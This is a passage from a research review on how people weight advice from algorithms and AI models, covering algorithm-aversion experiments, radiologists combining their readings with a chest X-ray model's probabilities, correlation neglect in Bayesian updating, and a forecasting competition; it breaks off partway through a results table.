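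The results also don't carry over directly to forecasts of future events. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts of such events tend to be too close to 50%, so a user who learned to discount a model's confidence on quiz questions could adjust its forecasts in the wrong direction.

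## Laboratory experiments on advice from an algorithm

Overconfident people stand to gain from advice, but they usually take less of it than they should, whoever gives it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from experiments with 17,296 people. When experimenters described the adviser neutrally, for example as another participant, people moved 37% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser sounded poor, such as a novice, and 48% when the advice sounded good, such as an expert's estimate or the average of several people's estimates. The description of the adviser was the only factor that independently predicted how far people moved overall. Their age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

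People therefore respond to an adviser's quality, but probably too little. If a person and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the ideal weight on the advice is 50%, so 37% is somewhat low. An average of many people's estimates is usually much more accurate than one person's, so it should get well over half the weight. The 48% may therefore be further from ideal than the 37%.

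Psychologists disagree about why people discount advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. This fits evidence that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about it. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people also fear a mediocre adviser's bad advice more than they value the good advice, and so treat mediocre and poor advisers much alike. The small gap between 32% and 37% is consistent with this. Other researchers think people overrate their own judgement, or that taking advice threatens their independence. A wish for independence should make people in individualist cultures discount advice more, but Bailey and colleagues found no sign of this.

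If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, we would expect them to discount a model's forecast more than a person's, since a model's workings are usually harder to see. If they discount advice because they overrate their own judgement, we would expect them to discount both about equally.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, reported five experiments on the narrower question of how people react after seeing a model make mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and forecast how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same information.

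Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth. The choice applied to all ten applicants, so nobody could mix the two sources.

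The model was slightly better than the participants. In the practice stage, its forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts. The model had a bigger advantage in two further experiments, in which participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants were off by about eight ranks on average, compared with about four for the model.

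In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had also seen their own results. Most of them (83% across the five experiments) had watched the model do better than the human forecaster. These people still chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. The pattern also held in an experiment where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

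Confidence ratings from the first experiment help explain the choice. On a five-point scale, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at a little over 3, and those who had seen them rated it at about 2.5. People's confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group, so those who had seen the model's errors trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves. But across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

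Some of the loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had seen its results still expected about 15. People also became more realistic about themselves. The control group expected to get 17 states exactly right, and those who had practised expected about 8, when the true figure was 2. People learned that both the model and they themselves were less accurate than they had thought, but only the model was chosen less often as a result. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

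### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 high-school students on a maths test. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts completely.

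The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% with adjustments of up to ten points, 71% with up to five, and 68% with up to two. An adjustment of two points can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have valued having some say over the forecast more than being able to fix it. On average, they also adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by five points when the limit was ten and by 1.3 when it was two.

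More people used the model under these rules, so forecasts generally became more accurate. The exception was one group in an airline experiment with 1,040 people. This group could overrule ten forecasts by any amount, and 77% of them chose the model, but the group's errors were no smaller than those of people who could not change the model's forecasts at all. Some of them had made large changes and lost the benefit of using the model. The researchers concluded that limiting the size of adjustments may be better than limiting their number.

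In the maths experiment, one group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average. Those in the group that could not change the model made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and the difference was 18.7 points. If the two groups would have made similar forecasts unaided, the people with free use moved about 56% of the way to the model's forecasts. The same calculation for the airline experiment gives 67%. People with free use saw the model's forecast before settling on their own, which probably increased its influence. Even so, they gave the model more than half the weight when they could combine its forecast with their own view, although two thirds of the population they came from rejected it outright.

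In a final experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people use the model first and then decide whether to continue. Those who had been free to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again. Other remedies have smaller effects on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23, which is small by the usual conventions. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm, such as telling them how many others found it useful, had a larger effect of 0.55.

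### Preferring advice labelled as an algorithm's

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), measured how much weight participants gave to advice instead of asking them to make an outright choice. They gave participants identical numbers as advice and varied only whether the label said it came from an algorithm or from people.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
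|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

For the first three tasks, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, which the researchers could truthfully attribute either to people or to an algorithm. Participants learned almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, yet they gave its advice more weight than advice attributed to people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount advice mainly because they can't see the adviser's reasons.

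Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, and asked them to predict how much weight people would give each source of advice. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more.

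People who preferred the algorithm still used it too little. In another experiment, 671 people learned that the advice they received came from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The researchers put the ideal weights at 0.5 for one other person and 1 for the average of 314, so people underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

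Experienced forecasters did not show this preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on four questions, including the chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted advice under either label, as Rebholz's experts did.

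Logg and colleagues report that relying less on the advice made the professionals less accurate, because members of the public forecast better than the professionals when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But the accuracy comparison used only three events, and the advice gave a 12% chance to one that happened. On the version of the Brier score that counts errors on both possible answers, the advice averaged about 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for saying 50% every time. Three events are too few to show whether professionals are generally wrong to rely less on such advice.

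### How the two findings fit together

The two groups' results are compatible. Before seeing any errors, participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or were about evenly split, as Logg and colleagues point out. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that support for the model falls once people have watched it perform, which Logg and colleagues' participants never did.

Both groups also used the airline task, so some of their results can be compared. In every row of this table, people had to choose between the model and a human forecaster.

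| Source | Alternative to the model | What people knew about its errors | Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant | Nothing | None | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | Themselves | Nothing | None | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, follow-up | Themselves | Average size | None | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, follow-up | Themselves | Average size | Up to 5 ranks | 75% |

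The fall from 88% to 66% comes from a randomised comparison, so having oneself as the alternative reduces support for the model. The rise from 47% to 75% also comes from a randomised comparison. The fall from 66% to 47% is weaker evidence, because it compares people from different experiments, and the first group was choosing for one forecast while the second was choosing for 20. It still suggests that merely hearing how large a model's errors are can put people off using it.

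Making people choose between a model's forecast and their own can also make a mild preference look like rejection. Someone who thinks the best forecast would put 45% of the weight on the model and 55% on their own view will choose their own, and the experiment will count them as refusing the model. If they can adjust a number instead, their weight of advice will be 0.45, which is higher than people usually give another person. Someone who sees a model's probability and then states their own is also adjusting a number, so the experiments on weight are the better guide to what they will do. If they also see how past forecasts turned out, the 2015 experiments suggest that the weight will fall, although those experiments did not measure weights.

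### Perceived ability and the need for personal treatment

Researchers have since compared reactions to people and machines in many other settings. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in studies that met both conditions, and preferred humans by 0.50 in the rest.

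People seem to prefer humans to AI about as strongly when AI seems less capable or the task calls for personal treatment as when both are true. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an analysis without eight outliers, in which people preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations when AI seemed capable but the task called for personal treatment. The preference was 0.47 when AI seemed less capable and the task did not call for personal treatment, and 0.36 when AI seemed less capable and the task did call for it. Results also varied a lot between studies. Even when AI seemed capable and the task did not call for personal treatment, the range expected to contain 80% of true effects ran from a slight preference for humans (0.14) to a strong preference for AI (0.67).

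This account fits many of the experiments above, since watching a model make mistakes should lower people's opinion of its ability. It fits others less well. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought humans were better than the model at treating each business student as an individual, but did not think so about US states. Yet seeing the model's errors reduced its use in both tasks. People also preferred the algorithm's advice in the dating task of Logg and colleagues, where personal taste might seem to matter most.

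The meta-analysis also covers more than forecasts, including job interviews, news articles, self-driving cars and restaurant robots. The preference for AI was stronger for robots than for intangible algorithms, and stronger in what people said than in what they did. Both differences suggest that the 0.27 may overstate how strongly people favour a model when it gives them a probability and the study measures how far they move their own forecast towards it.

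### Newer experiments with AI advice

Two papers from 2026 measure how people combine their own view with advice that they believe comes from modern AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand, so the experiment tests how people treat the labels and does not measure how accurate current AI systems are.

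When both AI advisers were present, the weights that best described the final forecasts were 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal assistant. The two advisers together received 0.65, the same weight that the city's AI received when it was the only adviser. Adding the personal assistant seems to have reduced the weight on the city's AI rather than the weight on the participant's own forecast. The comparison is rough because all participants went through the conditions in the same order and the tasks differed between conditions.

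In the single-adviser rounds, the estimated weight on each adviser's forecast depended heavily on the method of calculation. Weights fitted to all the answers together were 0.65 for the city's AI, 0.55 for the personal assistant and 0.55 for the human expert. When the researchers calculated the usual ratio and averaged it by person, the weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, so the city's AI moved from the highest weight to the lowest. The fitted weights give more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. Because the order changes with the method and the margins of error are wide, these data are not good evidence that participants favoured either the AI systems or the expert.

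In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but 25% with a ten-character one, partly because many attempts failed. Of the 69 participants, 20 never saw it in these rounds. Weight of advice covers only cases where people saw the advice, so it can overstate a model's influence when looking at the forecast takes effort.

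Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used advice that language models actually wrote. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, then saw a recommendation and could revise their choice. Half saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, both leading models then but long superseded now. Participants knew that the advice came from AI but not which model produced it.

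After seeing the advice, 81% revised their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved in the recommended direction, going about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the risky and cautious recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. This average combines the fifth of people who ignored the advice with a majority who compromised. Adding a short paragraph of explanation made no detectable difference. This is further evidence against the idea that people hold back because they can't see an adviser's reasons, although such a short explanation may not reveal much.

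The experiment can't show whether 37% was too little, because a pension portfolio has no single correct answer and the study had no human adviser for comparison. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return for that risk. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that when people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, the weight they give each depends only weakly on which is more informative. People who do this will rely too little on a good model and may rely too much on a poor one.

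### Whether overconfidence causes under-use

If people neglect a model because they overrate their own judgement, better calibration should make them use it more. A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave early support to this idea. People picked baseball's most valuable player from three candidates for each of 19 years. The researchers told them that always picking the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and did worse. But they may have used it less because they enjoyed applying their knowledge, so the result does not show that overconfidence was the cause.

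Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to test directly whether overconfidence makes people neglect decision aids, by reducing it. Participants imagined they were new lawyers assessing potential jurors, who were real people from a national survey. From five facts, such as age, political party and religious attendance, they judged whether each juror thought terminally ill patients should be able to end their own lives. They also gave a probability that their answer was right. A statistical equation correctly classified 77% of the cases used to build it and 74% of new ones. Participants with access to the equation could click a button to see its answer for any juror.

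The first experiment had 114 students. Those with access to the equation looked at it for only 30 to 43% of jurors, depending on the group. They got 65% of answers right, compared with about 61% for students without access. Both groups would have done much better by always following the equation. Afterwards, students who had received no feedback estimated that they had been right in 61% of the cases where they disagreed with the equation, but the true figure was about 24%. Other students were told the correct answer after each of 120 practice cases, but this did not make the probabilities they gave less overconfident.

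The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, tried two other methods. One was a graph that compared people's average confidence with their percentage of correct answers. The graph reduced neither overconfidence nor neglect of the equation. The other method made people stop regularly and ask themselves whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These people later looked at the equation for about 44% of jurors, compared with 28% for the other participants, but they were no less overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the exercise may simply have made them familiar with the equation.

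In the third experiment, with 75 students, the researchers made the graph harder to ignore. After 60 practice cases, students who saw the graph had to state from memory their average confidence, their percentage of correct answers, and how far and in which direction they should shift their confidence. They did not learn that an equation was available until they had done this.

| | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
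|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% of cases | 68% of cases |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |

This was the only method that both reduced overconfidence and increased use of the equation. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10 points to 6 because accuracy rose, while average confidence was the same in both groups. The evidence that the feedback first lowered people's confidence comes from a small separate test without the equation. In that test, average confidence was 71% with the feedback and 75% without it, and accuracy was similar.

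The experiment therefore supports the idea that overconfidence contributes to neglect, but there is another possible explanation. The feedback also told students how often they were right, which in the separate test was less than 60% of the time. Even a student who was never overconfident would then have a good reason to consult an equation that is right about three quarters of the time. Knowing one's own accuracy is closely related to being calibrated, and the feedback improved both.

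Overconfidence is probably not the only cause. In the first experiment, students with more favourable attitudes to statistics tended to look at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54). The relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not statistically significant in the third, so it is unclear how much dislike of statistics contributes.

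## Radiologists shown a model's probabilities

Most laboratory experiments measure how far people move towards a model's forecast, but not how much of the model's information they already had. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated both for radiologists reading chest X-rays in a version of their normal work. On average, the radiologists were no more accurate when they saw a model's probabilities, although the model alone was more accurate than most of them.

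### How the experiment worked

The 227 radiologists assessed X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays, and its only input is the image.

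For each patient, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each of several conditions was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. Before starting, they read about the model's past performance and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

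Comparing a radiologist's answers on the same patient with and without the model is useful, but the radiologist may remember the first answer. The researchers therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients once. In the second, 33 radiologists each assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the model and then again with it.

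Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists assessed every patient from the X-ray and the clinical history, and a condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The participants disagreed with the panel in about 19% of cases. The radiologists who had originally reported on these patients disagreed with it at the same rate, so the participants were probably working about as carefully as usual.

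### The average effect

The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Given a random patient with the condition and a random one without it, the model assigns the first a higher probability 85% of the time. By this measure it beat 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the model's reached 88%, so the radiologists had some information that the model lacked.

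The table shows how far radiologists' probabilities were, on average, from the model's probability and from the panel's verdict, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| Information besides the X-ray | Distance from the model | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Model's probabilities | 0.172 | 0.229 |
| Clinical history | 0.211 | 0.217 |
| Both | 0.173 | 0.221 |

Radiologists used the model's probabilities, moving their own about 18% closer to them. This suggests less movement than the 37% typical of laboratory studies, though the 18% is not quite a weight of advice, because two readings of the same X-ray differ somewhat even without the model. The movement did not bring radiologists closer to the panel, and the margin of error allows an improvement of at most about 0.005, or 2%. Clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4% closer. Readings took about 4%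 longer with the model.

The evidence that clinical history helps radiologists is weaker than the evidence that the model's probabilities don't. The specialists on the panel had also read the history, so radiologists who read it may have agreed with them more without being more accurate. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average view of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit of history disappeared, and showing the model's probabilities made radiologists clearly less accurate. The model's advantage over radiologists also depends on using the panel as the standard. It beat only 43% of radiologists when judged against other participants who had seen the history.

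The distance measure also rewards extreme answers, because it does not square the differences. The panel found the two conditions in 14.7% of cases, so always answering zero would have scored 0.147, far better than the radiologists did. To check whether miscalibration had distorted the results, the researchers replaced each radiologist's probabilities with the frequencies at which the panel had found disease. For calibrated probabilities, the average distance is twice the Brier score, so this replacement removes most of the problem. The effect of the model was still zero, and the effect of clinical history shrank to 0.002 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

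*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same radiologists' assessments of all 15 findings for which the model gave a probability. The radiologists were on the same side of 50% as the panel in 90.1% of assessments without the model and 90.6% with it. The gain is small, and the measure is weak because most of the findings are rare. Answering "absent" every time would have agreed with the panel in roughly 94% of cases.

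Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the model. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by 0.49 points for each standard deviation of calibration measured this way. This fits the idea that people who know how often they are right make better use of advice, but it is only a correlation, and it was not statistically significant when Martin used a standard binned measure of calibration error.

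### Where help turned into harm

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a probability below 20%, meaning the condition was probably absent. They became less accurate, and made more wrong decisions about follow-up, when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had probabilities above 80% to tell what happened in that range.

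Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologist's own unaided probability. The model helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. Some of this second pattern may be chance. Radiologists who give a healthy patient a 5% probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on another, whether or not they see the model's probability. Sorting by the model's probability avoids this problem because it doesn't change between readings.

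Reluctance to use the model alone can't easily explain why radiologists became less accurate in the middle range. Ignoring a forecast brings no benefit, and using it too little still brings a small one. To become less accurate, radiologists had to move their estimates in the wrong direction or too far.

### Combining two probabilities

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to convert them to odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates 50%, or odds of 1, and the model gives 60%, or odds of 1.5. The model's odds are 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 times the odds for an average patient. If the model's evidence were entirely separate from the radiologist's, the radiologist should multiply their own odds by 6, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability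 of 86%.

If the radiologist's 50% and the model's 60% were independent, combining them would give 86%. This is higher than either forecast because both are well above the 20% probability for a patient nobody has examined, and two separate reasons to suspect disease are stronger than one. But both forecasts come from the same image. If they are based on the same cloudy patch, there is only one reason to suspect disease, and the right answer stays close to 50% or 60%. A radiologist who says 86% has counted the patch twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating two forecasts as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same information.

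Giving the model too little weight is a different error, and the two errors can interact. In odds, under-weighting the model means raising its multiplier to a power below 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a power of 0.26 for their radiologists, which shrinks a multiplier of 6 to 1.6. The next table keeps the radiologist's probability at 50% and the base rate at 20%. It assumes that the model is calibrated and has used all of the radiologist's evidence and more, so the model's probability is the right answer.

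| Model's probability, and the right answer | Answer with double counting | Answer with double counting and too little weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 61% |
| 30% | 63% | 53% |
| 10% | 31% | 45% |

In the first row, the errors almost cancel. Double counting alone would make the radiologist's estimate much too high, but under-weighting brings it back close to the correct value.

In the second row, the radiologist had said 50%, so the model's 30% should lower the estimate. But a radiologist who treats the 30% as separate evidence raises the estimate, because 30% is above the base rate and so seems to be another sign of disease. Under-weighting the model's forecast makes the increase smaller, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

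In the last row, the two errors compound. The model's 10% already accounts for whatever worried the radiologist. A radiologist who counts that worry again arrives at 31%, and one who also under-weights the model arrives at 45%.

If the evidence were separate, the correct probability in the first row would be 86%, and under-weighting alone would leave the radiologist at 61%. So the same cautious answer can be nearly perfect or much too low, depending on how much the evidence overlaps.

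### Comparing radiologists with an ideal user

To find out which errors the radiologists made, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal Bayesian, someone who gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves. They used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the model. A machine-learning method estimated how often the panel found disease for each combination of a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the model's. They then fitted this equation, in a form that goes back to the economist David Grether:

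log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(multiplier from the model)

For an ideal user, b and d are both 1, and the multiplier includes only what the model adds to the radiologist's own evidence. If b is below d, the radiologist gives the model too little weight. To test for double counting, the researchers compared this multiplier with one calculated as if the model's evidence and the radiologist's were independent.

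The independent version fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.3, compared with 32.2 for a version that allowed for overlap on the condition in question and 29.3 for one that also used the patient's other conditions. In the best version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists therefore seem to have made both errors.

The direction in which radiologists changed their probabilities supports this. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own on average, though an ideal user would have lowered it. They lowered their probabilities when the model's was close to zero. This contradicts another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists simply report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease.

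Another test grouped the assessments by how someone who double counts would move compared with an ideal user. Negative numbers in the table mean radiologists got closer to the panel.

| Movement of someone who double counts | Share of assessments | Actual change in distance | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than ideal | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, further than ideal | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
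| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Averaged over all the assessments, the ideal user gets about 0.08 closer to the panel, which reduces the distance by about a third. Part of this gain comes from correcting the radiologist's own miscalibration rather than from using the model well. Recalibrating the unaided probabilities alone reduced their distance to the panel from 0.226 to 0.187, so perhaps as much as half of the possible gain would be available without the model.

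The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for under-weighting. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' unaided probabilities before putting them into the equation, the independent version of the equation still fitted best, though all three versions fitted much worse than before. But b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the radiologists now appeared to give the two sources almost equal weight.

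The equation doesn't show why the radiologists made these errors, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the model. The model's probabilities seem to have been too high. In the first design they averaged about 0.31, while the panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases. Radiologists who took these probabilities literally would have overestimated the chance of disease even if they combined the evidence correctly.

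### When a more accurate model helps less

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the problem in general terms. They prove that, for squared error and similar scores,

benefit of assistance = value of the model's new information − penalty for misuse

The first term, the value of the new information, is how much an ideal user's expected error would fall after adding the model's forecast to what the person already knows. For squared error, the second term, the penalty, is the average squared gap between the ideal answer and the person's actual answer. If the penalty exceeds the value of the new information, the person would do better without the model.

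To study how overlap affects the two terms, they imagine someone estimating an unknown quantity from a pool of equally informative clues. The person and the model each have some of the clues. Overlap is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the model is but treats all of its clues as new.

Their formulas give the results below for three invented models. Expected squared error is scaled so that someone with no clues has an error of 1, and the person alone has an error of 0.5.

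| Error of the model alone | Overlap | New information | Penalty for misuse | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.037 | −0.011 |

The second model is more accurate than the first but helps only a third as much, because the person already has most of its clues and counts them twice. The third model is as accurate as the second, but the person would do better to ignore it.

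Amin and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In complementarity, the person with the model does better than either alone. In impairment, the person does best without seeing the model's forecast. In automation, the model does best without the person. An ideal user would never do worse than the model alone, so in this framework automation is the best choice only because people misuse the forecast.

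Whether a person should ignore the model, combine its forecast with their own or leave the decision to it depends on how good the model is and on the overlap, which is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below half, even a weak model helps, and the person should leave the decision to it only if it is very good. Between half and three quarters, a weak model does harm, a better one helps, and an even better one should decide alone. On the scale used above, a model with an overlap of two thirds begins to help once it has about 0.67 times as many clues as the person, and should take over at about 1.11 times. Above three quarters, whichever of the two is more accurate should always decide alone. A better model doesn't necessarily overlap less with its user, because if it draws more clues from the same pool, the share the person already has stays about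 the same.

Unlike the person in this theory, the radiologists also gave the model too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) adds trust to the theory for yes-or-no decisions and applies it to data on people working with language models. Too little trust can compensate for double counting, so the best level of trust depends on the model's ability and on how much its information overlaps with the person's. Persuading radiologists to trust a model more could therefore make them less accurate, unless they also learn to recognise the information they share with it. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment suggests training people to combine probabilities and designing AI tools to allow for what their users already know.

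### Giving each case to the person or the model

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how a hospital should use the model's probability to assign each patient to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees that probability. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, and they estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was typically about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

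When the model's probability was close to zero, radiologists did better with it than without it, but the model alone did best. When the probability was in the middle of the range, unaided radiologists did best. The hospital should therefore usually give a case either to the model alone or to an unaided radiologist. For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's probability. Compared with giving every case to an unaided radiologist, the policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

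If radiologists used the model's probabilities ideally, the model would handle only 21% of cases alone, even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, and radiologists who could see its probability would handle the rest. The case for keeping radiologists and the model apart therefore depends on how people currently use such forecasts. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also argue for a clear separation of roles.

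Such a policy might work less well in practice. The calculation treats one condition at a time, but an X-ray report covers many, and the model may be confident about one and unsure about another. Radiologists might also read the cases differently if they knew they received only those on which the model was unsure.

The experiment resembled ordinary work in many ways, but the radiologists moved sliders instead of writing reports, and their answers had no consequences for patients. Bonuses for accuracy made no detectable difference. The researchers tested only one model, which could not read the clinical history. A newer model with access to the history might be more accurate, but it would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologist.

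The radiologists also had little chance to learn when the model was worth following, because they did not find out after each case whether they or the model had been closer to the panel. Behaviour does change with longer use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they began using an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They came to rely on the tool more, but that does not necessarily mean they became more accurate. Patient mortality did not change.

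## Forecasters of world events given model forecasts

Agarwal and colleagues could score radiologists only against a panel of specialists. But questions about world events, such as where an exchange rate will stand in three months, get a clear answer on a known date, so researchers can score forecasters against what happened, often over months of repeated forecasting. Until that date, forecasters can look up almost anything and revise their probabilities. The earliest of these studies used simple statistical models, and later ones used language models. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals.

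### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The US intelligence community's research agency, which had funded the earlier forecasting tournament, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could improve on crowds of people. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial that ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 participants and 398 questions on subjects such as petrol prices in Nairobi, battle deaths and flu cases. Participants came from an online labour market. Those on the researchers' own platform earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, and the most accurate won prizes.

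The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three groups. One group saw charts of past data, and another saw the same charts with a model's forecast added. The third group could also change the model's settings or adjust its forecast. The forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series of numbers using its own past values. Charts and forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The agency's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a different platform, who saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

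The table gives Brier scores standardised for each question, so 0 is average, 1 is one standard deviation worse, and negative scores are better than average. A quarter of scores were better than the figure in the last column.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
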